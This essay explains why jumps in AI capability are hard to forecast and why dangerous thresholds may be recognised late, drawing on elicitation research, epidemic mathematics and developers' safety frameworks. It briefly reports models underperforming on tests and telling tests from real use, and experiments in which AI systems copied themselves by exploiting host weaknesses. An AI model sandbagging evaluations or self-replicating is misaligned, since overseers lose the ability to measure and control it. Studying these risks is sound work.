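# Forecasting sudden jumps in AI capability, and why dangerous thresholds may be recognised only afterwards

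## What a capability jump is and what it means to miss one

An AI capability is a system's ability to do a particular kind of task under stated conditions, such as translating a legal letter, or breaking into a computer network within a day using a given set of tools. A dangerous threshold is the level of capability above which a specified serious harm becomes feasible, and developers and governments want to know when a system will reach one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically contain "if-then" commitments, under which a company adds safeguards once its models reach a threshold it set in advance. Such commitments offer little protection if nobody notices that a model has reached the threshold.

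A capability jump is a rise in capability much larger than you would expect from the earlier trend. Many capabilities improve steadily enough to forecast by extending the trend, but others seem to go from absent to reliable between one model and the next. People can miss a jump by failing to forecast it or by failing to notice it once it has happened, and the two failures have different causes.

### How developers build and test a language model

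A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The first and most expensive stage of training resembles autocomplete, as *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) explains. The network takes in a text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the actual next word would get a higher probability in a similar context. Developers run this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, they reward outputs that people prefer, or outputs such as proofs and code that pass an automatic check. The main objective is to predict the next word rather than to learn any particular skill, and Bengio and colleagues list this mismatch among the reasons developers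 find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do.

Scale is the size of a training run: the number of weights, the amount of text, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used. The largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the figure for the most compute-hungry models has grown about fivefold a year. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that training compute predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, very well, but predicts its performance on particular tasks much less well. On BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 language tasks, scores across the whole collection tend to rise with scale, but scores on a single task may climb gradually, leap, stay level or even fall. A developer can therefore know quite precisely how well the next model will predict text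 without knowing whether it will be able to do a given job. Training compute has also become a less complete measure of what goes into a model, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers.

Researchers mostly measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model got right in a particular set-up. It can overstate the model's capability if the questions had leaked into the training data, or if a multiple-choice format let the model find the answer by a shortcut.

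A test can also understate a model's capability, which is the worse error for anyone watching for a dangerous threshold. A model by itself only produces text. To do a long piece of work, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that may finish a task in a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, but never completes it in a simpler one. The wider effort to bring out what a model can do is called elicitation. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as writing prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of many answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites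 research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that is between one and two years of growth. Two competent teams testing the same model at the same time could disagree by that much. Results also depend on the testing budget. In one set of the institute's cyber range tests, which measure a model's ability to attack a simulated network, scores were still rising at the largest budget the testers tried.

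### Three things that people call sudden

Disputes about sudden progress often turn on what the speaker has put on the horizontal axis.

A capability can jump when plotted against scale. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the usual pattern as near-random performance up to some size, then a steep rise. Suppose a developer trains six models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and tests them all on the same kind of cipher. The first five solve 1 or 2% of the ciphers and the sixth solves 70%. This jump against scale need not happen quickly. If compute grows fivefold a year, the last tenfold increase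 takes about seventeen months, and if companies release a model every two months along the way, the public may see the ability improve gradually.

Capability can jump over time even when it rises steadily with scale. Imagine a test on which models gain six points with every doubling of compute. A company has doubled its compute with each release and gained six points each time. Then a new data centre opens, the next model gets thirty-two times the compute of the last one, and the score rises by thirty points. Someone who knew about the data centre could have forecast this by extending the trend, but an outside forecaster with only the release dates and past scores could not. Better elicitation can also produce a jump without a new model. Bengio and colleagues illustrate "emergent capabilities" with the addition of large numbers, which improved sharply once researchers prompted models to work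 step by step.

The consequences of a capability can jump even when the capability improves gradually. Suppose a model forges invoices. Each attempt costs a criminal one dollar in computing time, each forgery that gets past the accounts department brings in ten dollars, and the model's success rate rises by one percentage point a month. At 9%, a successful forgery costs about eleven dollars, so the criminal loses money. Two months later, at 11%, it costs about nine dollars, and fraudsters have a reason to start. The companies that receive the invoices see almost no forgeries for a long time, then suddenly a great many. The success rate stayed on its trend throughout, so this is not a capability jump as defined above, and a forecaster who tracked the rate and knew the break-even point could have predicted the month. OpenAI similarly recommends that testers who can repeat attempts consider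 the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate, because a low rate may still be enough for an attacker who can afford to keep trying.

### When a threshold is crossed, when a test shows it, and when people accept it

The crossing is the moment a system first has a capability above the threshold, whether or not anyone knows it. The system includes the harness, which is the software around the model, so a crossing can happen when a company finishes training a model or, perhaps months later, when somebody writes a better harness for it. Anyone who wants to date a crossing has to decide beforehand which tools and how large a budget to allow.

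The first test to show the capability comes after the model has acquired it, sometimes long after. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, starts from the premise that researchers have in many cases drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A company may also test rarely or use a weak harness. Bengio and colleagues report that models have recently become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that some have performed below their ability in experiments.

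Then the people responsible have to accept the result. They can dispute a positive test by arguing that it was unfair or that the threshold was meant to describe something else. The forum post *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* complains that people normally argue about definitions after a model with the new capability has been deployed. The post is a polemic and does not measure the delay, but such disputes are familiar in organisations that would lose money by agreeing. Developers can also act before they have proof. In 2025 several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

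Recognition lag is the time between an event and the moment the people responsible learn of it. When an AI system crosses a capability threshold, the lag consists of the wait for a test that shows the capability and the wait for people to accept the result. Frequent testing and better elicitation shorten the first wait. They do little for the second, which depends more on whether the parties agreed beforehand what result would count and what they would then do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) had such agreements in mind when they built a quantitative model of dangerous-capability testing as a source of early warning. They suggest that policymakers may wish to tie a policy to the moment when the estimated danger passes a set level.

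The term comes from economics. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman on the lag between the need for action and the recognition of that need. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates American business cycles, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists when the committee announced each of twelve turning points since 1980. The delays range from 4 to 21 months, and average about seven months for peaks and fifteen for troughs. In June 2020 the committee announced that a recession had begun after February, but it later determined that the recession had already ended in April. Part of the delay is deliberate, because the committee waits until no doubt remains and the statistical agencies have revised their data. The parallel is imperfect in one way that helps AI forecasters. Nobody can be certain of a peak on the day, because it depends on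 a later decline. But a model above a dangerous threshold already has the capability, so a good enough test could in principle detect it immediately.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The statement that dangerous thresholds "may be recognised only afterwards" can mean that people usually learn the date of a crossing only after it happens or, more strongly, that nobody can make a useful forecast beforehand. A forecast is useful here if it lets the people responsible have precautions in place before the crossing without having to maintain them for so long that they give up.

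The weak form can hold while the strong form fails, as a hypothetical timeline shows. A company has set a threshold for a certain kind of cyberattack. Its precautions are tighter security and better filters, which take five months to install.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 January | A forecaster gives a 10% chance of a crossing by the end of June and an 80% chance by the end of December |
| 1 February | The company starts installing its precautions |
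| 1 July | The precautions are in place |
| 3 September | A new model finishes training and, with tools that already exist, could carry out the attack: the crossing |
| 25 September | The company tests the model in a simple harness, and it fails |
| 12 November | An outside team tests it in a better harness, and it succeeds |
| 15 December | The company repeats the test and accepts the result |

The recognition lag is 103 days, 70 of them before any test showed the capability. In September nobody knew about the capability, and the company even had a misleading test result, so the weak form is true of this case. The January forecast was vague about the date but still good enough, because its window was narrow compared with how long the company was willing to keep its precautions running. If the capability had been a jump that the earlier trend put ten years away, the forecaster would have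 given it a tiny probability for the year, the company would have done nothing in February, and the strong form would have been true of this threshold.

The website If Anyone Builds It, which argues that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal, comes near the strong form. Its page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* says there is a strong chance that nobody will know when such AI is coming until it is too late for the international community to act. This is mainly a claim about dates, and a company or government can prepare without knowing the date. By contrast, Snell and colleagues could in some cases use small models to predict whether models with up to four times the compute would have an ability. At the current growth in compute, that gives about ten months' notice. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes a broader claim in its title than in its limitations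 section, which acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, meaning a measurable change that comes before them. Still, the successful predictions show that the strong form does not hold for every capability. It may yet hold for those that could do serious harm, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are.

To assess one capability, a forecaster first has to define the threshold in terms of the harm, clearly enough that two people looking at the same system would agree on whether it had crossed. The forecaster then chooses a measure, since the same progress can look smooth on one score and abrupt on another. The next step is to set a starting expectation from how often jumps have happened and how well earlier forecasters did. The forecaster extrapolates the trend from there, watching for signs that it has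 broken, and looks inside training runs and at smaller models for changes that come before the ability. Someone then has to test the actual system, with elicitation strong enough that a failure is good evidence that the system lacks the ability. Finally, the people responsible decide how far below the threshold to begin precautions, based on how much of the crossing the earlier steps would have let them see.

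## Stating the threshold in terms of harm, and the comparison with pathogens

The terms "human-level" AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) don't refer to any particular harm, though a forecaster might choose one of them first as a dangerous threshold. AGI usually means a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks. A virus has no intelligence, and the number of people it kills depends on a few properties, such as how readily it spreads and how often an infection is fatal. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made this argument in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their example is the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research repeats this example in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The three researchers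 call AGI "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity" in a passage that the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

Someone who waits for human-level AI may therefore be watching for the wrong thing. AI abilities have not arrived in the order people expected. Chess programs beat the world champion decades before any program could hold a conversation, and models that wrote fluent essays still miscounted the letters in a word. Knowing that a model is about as good as a junior programmer does not tell you whether it could break into a hospital's network. A system also does not need its own aims or plans to cause harm, because people can supply them. The makers of Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did all the planning themselves, including choosing the target and gathering the intelligence.

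General ability is a poor definition of danger, but it may still be a useful predictor. Rabies evolved its abilities over a very long time, whereas the dangerous abilities of a language model are mostly skills, such as finding flaws in software, and models with greater general ability tend to be better at them. Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that humans came to dominate stronger and faster animals through intelligence, especially collective intelligence.

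How useful this is depends on how closely a model's abilities rise together, which researchers dispute. If they rise together, a forecaster can extrapolate the common trend, but a minor dangerous ability is less likely to cause a minor incident before a major one occurs. If they rise independently, small incidents are more likely to come first, but a forecaster can infer little about one ability from progress in another.

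### When an outbreak becomes an epidemic

Some people, including Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, compare an AI system to a pathogen. Others worry that an AI system will help someone make a real pathogen. The mathematics of epidemics is mainly relevant to the comparison, because it shows how a small change in one property can produce an enormous change in harm.

Epidemiologists write R for the average number of people each case infects. Suppose one infected traveller arrives in a large town where nobody is immune. The traveller infects R people on average, they infect R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

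1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1−R).

If R is above 1 this sum has no limit, and what eventually stops the epidemic is a shortage of people left to infect. Let z be the share of the town infected by the end. If people mix at random, the infected people together make Rz infectious contacts for every inhabitant of the town, so the chance that a given person avoids all of them is exp(−Rz). The share who escape is also 1−z, which gives

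z = 1 − exp(−Rz).

For R below 1 the only solution is z = 0. Above 1 a second solution appears, and it grows quickly.

| R | Average cases from one introduction | Share infected if the outbreak takes hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | |
| 0.9 | 10 | |
| 0.99 | 100 | |
| 1.1 | | 18% |
| 1.5 | | 58% |
| 2 | | 80% |

In a town of a million people, an R of 0.9 means about ten cases per introduction. An R of 1.1, less than a quarter higher, means about 176,000 cases if the outbreak takes hold. By contrast, doubling the fatality rate only doubles the number of deaths. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms, but people almost never pass it on, so it does not cause human epidemics.

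Health officials can estimate how close a disease is to this threshold before an epidemic starts, because clusters of cases grow as R rises towards 1. By tracing contacts, they can estimate R as 1 − 1/m, where m is the average size of a cluster. If clusters average four cases, R is about 0.75.

Officials need a fair number of clusters to estimate R, because most are tiny and a few are large. In the simplest random model (a Poisson distribution of new infections per case), clusters at R = 0.9 average ten cases with a standard deviation of thirty. Officials could learn almost nothing about R from ten clusters, but with a hundred they could typically place it between about 0.86 and 0.92. R also has to change slowly. If a single mutation raises it from 0.5 to 1.5, officials see clusters of about two cases and then an epidemic.

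A pathogen can also pass the threshold without causing a large outbreak. In the same model, the chance that one introduction takes hold obeys the same equation as z, so at R = 1.1 it is only 18%. Five separate introductions would all die out 38% of the time. Officials could see five small outbreaks and wrongly conclude that R was still below 1.

### AI systems that copy themselves

A program that copies itself from computer to computer literally has an R. Imagine a network where one server in fifty is vulnerable, and each copy of an AI agent tries forty servers at random before defenders remove it and patch the machine. Its R is 40/50, or 0.8, and each release leads to about five infected servers. Now suppose the defenders get slower, so that each copy has time for sixty attempts. R rises to 1.2, although the agent's skill has not changed, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31%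 of the vulnerable servers. A threshold stated in terms of harm depends on the defences as well as the system, so anyone who states it as a level of capability has to say which defences they assume.

For this kind of harm, AI could in principle offer the same warning as a pathogen, since defenders who counted and traced the copies would see the clusters grow. It is less clear whether they would have time to, because a developer can replace a model with a much better one overnight, and R would then jump too suddenly to give warning. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt to do so, or copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. These experiments show that a system can make a copy, but not how many copies each copy would make against working defences, which a forecaster needs to know.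 Most other harms from AI have no R to measure, because a forged invoice or an attack on a power station does not produce the next one.

The PNAS paper goes further and considers systems that evolve as well as spread. It calls an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. The paper treats the level of complexity at which such evolution can sustain itself as a more critical milestone than AGI. Its main concern is that imperfect control breeds resistance, as antibiotics do, because the variants that escape are the ones that reproduce. The arithmetic of small outbreaks partly supports this. Every copy is another chance for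 a variant that spreads better, so a release at R = 0.9 offers about ten such chances on average, while one at R = 0.5 offers only two.

Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks it is much further off. He argues that humans still choose which systems survive, much as breeders choose which dogs reproduce. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that rewrites its own code, scores on coding tests set by people largely determine which versions have descendants. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, and that defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades.

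The chess example is weak because skill at chess doesn't enable a program to act outside the game. His point about who does the selecting is stronger, and Müller and colleagues only partly answer it. They reply that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. They also cite the precautionary principle to argue that society should act on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. That may be a reason to regulate early, but it doesn't define a threshold for forecasters to predict.

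Rana and Singh (2026) make a similar complaint in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal. They want regulators to assess five properties of a system: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist from one instance to the next, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access the system has to the outside world. This checklist is a better starting point than a level of intelligence. But ordinary AI agents with stored memories and a web browser already have some of these properties, so someone would still have to decide how much of each is too much.

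### Where the comparison breaks down

David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* makes the most direct criticism of the comparison, based on three differences. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, while AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, courts, markets and politics, few of which were designed to withstand it. Public health has tested ways to limit an outbreak, but the equivalents for AI are mostly theoretical. Laboratories have established rules for handling dangerous organisms and reporting disease, whereas Manheim found no agreement in AI even on what to report. Developers' safety frameworks have made part of this last point out of date, though these are largely rules that companies wrote for themselves.

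Several readers objected. One noted that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Another doubted that immunologists would call their subject well understood, and Manheim replied that they at least have accepted methods, such as laboratory tests and clinical trials, for testing whether something works. The most useful objection was that an analogy can support some points and undermine others, so it should be judged by the point someone is using it to make. Manheim partly accepted this. He does not object to the claim that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early against exponential growth. He objects to broad claims, such as that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens, and says that people often make them in practice.

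By the objector's standard, the comparison shows that something without intelligence can be deadly and that harm can rise abruptly while its cause rises slowly. It doesn't justify expecting a warning, because growing clusters of cases depend on a chain of transmission that most AI harms lack. Manheim's remark about attack surfaces also matters to forecasters. R and the fatality rate describe much of what a new virus would do to a population, but no two numbers do the same for an AI system with many separate routes to harm, so each route needs its own threshold.

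The analogy has nonetheless shaped policy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, loosely based the "AI safety levels" in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) on American biosafety levels, which prescribe how laboratories must handle dangerous organisms. A laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling and can look up the precautions, but an AI developer has to find out what its model can do before it can choose them.

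### How developers word their thresholds

Developers write separate thresholds for separate harms, and they mostly word them as tasks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. For each area it tracks, the company describes how an AI capability could lead to harm on that scale, then sets two levels. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger and calls for safeguards before release. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

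In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks "of all severity levels" that exploit them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given "only a high level desired goal". Both conditions come close to describing something a tester could observe, and neither refers to intelligence or compares the model with a person.

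The threshold's wording still leaves room for argument. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied the threshold to a model for the first time, and the expert-led tests it describes found chains of previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These are serious findings, but a sceptic could ask whether two kinds of software count as "many" systems. The meaning of "hardened" will also change as defenders improve, so a model could meet the condition one year and fail it the next. OpenAI avoided this problem in its High threshold for biology, which covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI measures that help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

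One of OpenAI's definitions has a recognition lag built into it. A model reaches Critical for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The second test, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, requires progress to continue at that rate for several months, so someone relying on it alone could confirm the crossing only months after the acceleration had begun.

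Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons, and Anthropic reworded it in May 2026. ConductAtlas's *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the earlier text as being about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the later text, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

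ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic characterised this as a clarification, but Anthropic (2026) states in its own list of policy changes that it revised the threshold to track the danger better. A model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing its specialists might have met the old description and not the new one. Forecasts of "CB-2" made in April and June therefore refer to slightly different events, and anyone who compares them needs to check which version each one used.

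Even a threshold with a number in it can be ambiguous. Anthropic's threshold for AI research was defined as compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The difference is large if computing power, rather than researchers' time, limits progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April 2026. Two months earlier, it had acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a previous version of the threshold had been reached was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

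Biosecurity advisers have tried starting from an observation instead of a prediction. *From capability uplift to capability governance* applies an if-then strategy that the American National Academies recommended. If AI agents appear that can turn a general biological goal into a series of laboratory steps, for instance, evaluators check whether the system only makes suggestions or can also place orders and control instruments, and the answer determines the safeguards. It is easier to agree on such an observation than on a level of danger, but the observation comes late by design, because the process starts only once the ability has appeared.

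### From added capability to expected deaths

A threshold stated as a task rests on the assumption that doing the task would lead to the harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate that connection for one narrow case, in which a lone attacker or a very small group releases a virus that starts an epidemic. His model combines six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would avoid detection and overcome other obstacles, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

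He compared today's baseline with a world in which AI helps with planning and raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. Without further safeguards, he estimated, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

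These expected deaths are averages over many years without an epidemic and a rare year with perhaps 2.5 million deaths. Righetti concludes that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The epidemic does seem large enough, but the definition doesn't include a probability, so we can't use it to decide whether a 1% annual chance is too high.

The calculation also has no equivalent of R = 1. The virus would have its own R, but the AI in this scenario does not change it, and Righetti keeps the chance of an attack taking off at about 20% throughout. The AI changes how many people could attempt an attack and how often they try, and in his model the risk is proportional to both. Help that reached half as many people would add roughly half as much risk. CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold for biology are therefore cutoffs that people chose, and the risk in this model does not jump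 at either one.

Such a threshold can still be worth having, and a forecaster can predict when a model will reach it, but deciding where to set it is harder. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance with AI assistance runs from 0.15% to 13%, so two people who agreed on how much risk to accept could still set the threshold at very different levels of capability.

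## Choosing a measure, and how steady progress turns into a sudden jump

Once a developer has defined a threshold as a task, a forecaster still has to choose what to count. If the task is breaking into a computer network and takes 32 steps, the forecaster could record the share of steps a model completes or the share of attempts in which it completes all of them. The share of steps can rise gradually from one model to the next while the share of attempts that succeed jumps from almost zero to more than half.

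### Why a long task fails until it suddenly succeeds

If each of a task's n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p<sup>n</sup>.

| Success rate per step | Whole task, 8 steps | Whole task, 32 steps | Whole task, 128 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 43% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 52% | 8% |
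| 0.99 | 92% | 72% | 28% |

Going from 0.90 to 0.99 means a tenth more successful steps, but about twenty-one times as many completed 32-step tasks.

The error rate on each step is q = 1 − p. When q is small, the success rate on the whole task, p<sup>n</sup>, is close to e<sup>−nq</sup>, so halving the error rate raises the success rate to its square root. A model that completes 1% of its attempts reaches 10% after one halving, then 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. To go from 10% to 90%, a developer has to cut the error rate about 22-fold, or four and a half halvings, however many steps the task has. If errors halve every four months, the climb takes about a year and a half. On a task with four times as many steps, the same climb happens eight months later.

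Compounding alone therefore keeps scores near zero for a long time, then raises them over what may be several releases. It produces a sudden jump only if the error rate also falls sharply in a single release. For example, a release that cut errors tenfold would raise a score of 10% to 79%.

Real steps differ in difficulty. If 31 of a task's 32 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and the last succeeds 5% of the time, the average step succeeds 97% of the time. A forecaster who put that average into the formula would expect 37% of attempts to succeed, when the true figure is 5%. Using the average always gives too high a forecast when steps are independent but unequal. In this case the whole task will become feasible at about the same time as the hard step, so the forecaster should track that step separately.

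Errors also tend to come in clusters, which has the opposite effect. If a model understands the target in half its attempts and makes no errors in them, but misunderstands it in the other half and gets 90% of steps right, its average success rate per step is 95%. The formula then gives a completion rate of 19%, but the model completes 52% of its attempts.

The largest correction comes from the model repairing its own errors. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of steps on the first try, notices 80% of its errors, and gets one more try at each of those. Its effective success rate per step rises to 98.8%, and its completion rate on 32 steps rises from 19% to 68%. Someone who tracked only first tries would see no progress from a model that couldn't notice its errors to one that could. Bengio and colleagues listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems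 still struggled with in February 2026, so a modest improvement in this ability could have a large effect. Repair can't help when an error can't be undone, as may be the case when an intruder sets off an alarm.

### Contests against an opponent

Many harms depend on beating somebody, such as a network's defenders or a bank's fraud team. Chess has a standard way to relate skill to results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

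E = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>).

Equally rated players score 50% on average. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's score to 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. The curve is flat at both ends, so a weak player can improve for years and still lose nearly every game against a much stronger one.

An argument that circulated in 2026 uses chess to explain why AI could become dangerous suddenly even if its ability improves steadily. On this view, the danger depends on whether a system can outwit people, and a system can go from doing so sometimes to doing so reliably within a short period of ordinary progress. Chess computers are supposed to show this. They gained about 50 rating points a year for forty years, and a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% of them ten years later.

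The numbers are inconsistent. Rearranging the formula gives D = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(E/(1 − E)), so an expected score of 90% corresponds to a lead of 382 points and one of 10% to a deficit of 382. Falling from 90% to 10% therefore requires a swing of 763 points, which would take about fifteen years at 50 points a year. After ten years, the grandmaster's expected score would have fallen only to 34%. Draws make the discrepancy larger, since a player who wins 90% of games and draws some of the rest has an expected score above 90%. The starting point is also doubtful, because a computer had already beaten the world champion in a match in 1997. At 50 points a year, the expected score never changes by more than about seven percentage points in a year, which few people would call sudden.

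Chess still supports the claim that consequences can arrive late and all together, but it counts against the idea that nobody could see them coming. A rating that rises 50 points a year for forty years gains 2,000 points, and the results change visibly during less than half of that time. Someone who looked only at who won would have learned little from the early decades, but someone who followed the ratings could have predicted the crossover to within a few years.

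Chess is a less reassuring comparison for abilities that have no ratings. It has players of every strength, so a program that always loses to grandmasters can still get an accurate rating by playing weaker opponents. To rate a model's ability to deceive a bank's staff in the same way, testers would need defenders with a range of known skill levels. Without them, testers couldn't tell whether a model that fails every time is 500 points behind or 1,500. At 50 points a year, that is a difference of twenty years.

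The argument also sets the danger point too late, near an even score, because an attacker who can keep trying does not need to win that often. A player 800 points behind has an expected score of only about 1%, but an attacker who succeeded in 1% of attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

Supporters of the argument also say that several dangerous abilities, such as persuasion, designing viruses and doing AI research, all depend on general intelligence and so may arrive close together. Needing all of them makes the change only slightly steeper. If a plan requires a system to win four separate contests, and its strength rises equally in all four, the chance that the plan works goes from 10% to 90% over 586 points, compared with 763 for a single contest. If one ability lags, the date depends mostly on that one, which a forecaster can track.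 Supporters reply that the other abilities would have grown much stronger by then. That is a good reason to expect worse harm when the last ability arrives, but it doesn't make the arrival harder to see.

Their best example is programming, where coding agents went from somewhat useful in February 2025 to apparently transforming the trade by November, through a series of ordinary model updates. The evidence is mostly users' impressions, but the change took only nine months, much less time than in chess. The formula gives the shape of the curve but not its speed, so a forecaster also needs to know the rate of progress. A system that gained 763 points in a year would make the whole swing in that year.

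### The jumps that researchers reported in 2022

Researchers saw similar jumps in language models' scores long before coding agents existed. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of these emergent abilities in 2022. The models are old and small by today's standards, but the dispute over these cases still affects how people interpret a sudden rise. These are some of the abilities, with the size of the model in which each first appeared.

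| Ability | Model | Training compute (operations) | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 175 billion |
| Benefiting from step-by-step prompts on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 68 billion |
| Multiple-choice examinations in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 175 billion |
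| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 540 billion |

On the last of these, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a differently designed model of similar size. PaLM later succeeded with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. Experts who knew GPT-3 well had mistaken an ability that a larger model could gain for one that the design ruled out.

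Factors other than scale also mattered. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than random guessing, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes to the architecture may explain this. They also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand to see which kinds showed jumps, but found no clear pattern, and arithmetic, the best-known example, showed them relatively rarely.

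Some of the apparent suddenness came from gaps between the models. In Gopher, another of the families, the next model after the one with 7.1 billion weights had 280 billion and was trained with 43 times as much compute. For Chinchilla, the gap in compute was 66-fold. Steady improvement within those gaps would look like a sudden jump on the chart, because nobody had trained a model in between.

### The case that the measure makes the jump

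In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Their explanation uses the same compounding as the 32-step break-in. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. Suppose its average error in predicting a token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows:

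loss = (N/c)<sup>α</sup>, with c positive and α negative.

The probability of getting one token right is then e<sup>−loss</sup>, and the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about (e<sup>−loss</sup>)<sup>L</sup>. An all-or-nothing score follows the second probability, so if L is large, the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply as the loss falls. A measure that counts wrong tokens follows L × (1 − e<sup>−loss</sup>), which changes gradually.

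Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. They asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits and every digit had to be right, scores jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same answers by the number of tokens that had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct each one. These scores improved steadily with model size.

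The number of questions also mattered. A model that solves 0.5% of problems has about a 61% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems, and its developer may conclude that it lacks the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict score, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts. The re-scoring and the larger test are the strongest part of their case because they explain a famous example in detail through smooth improvement alone.

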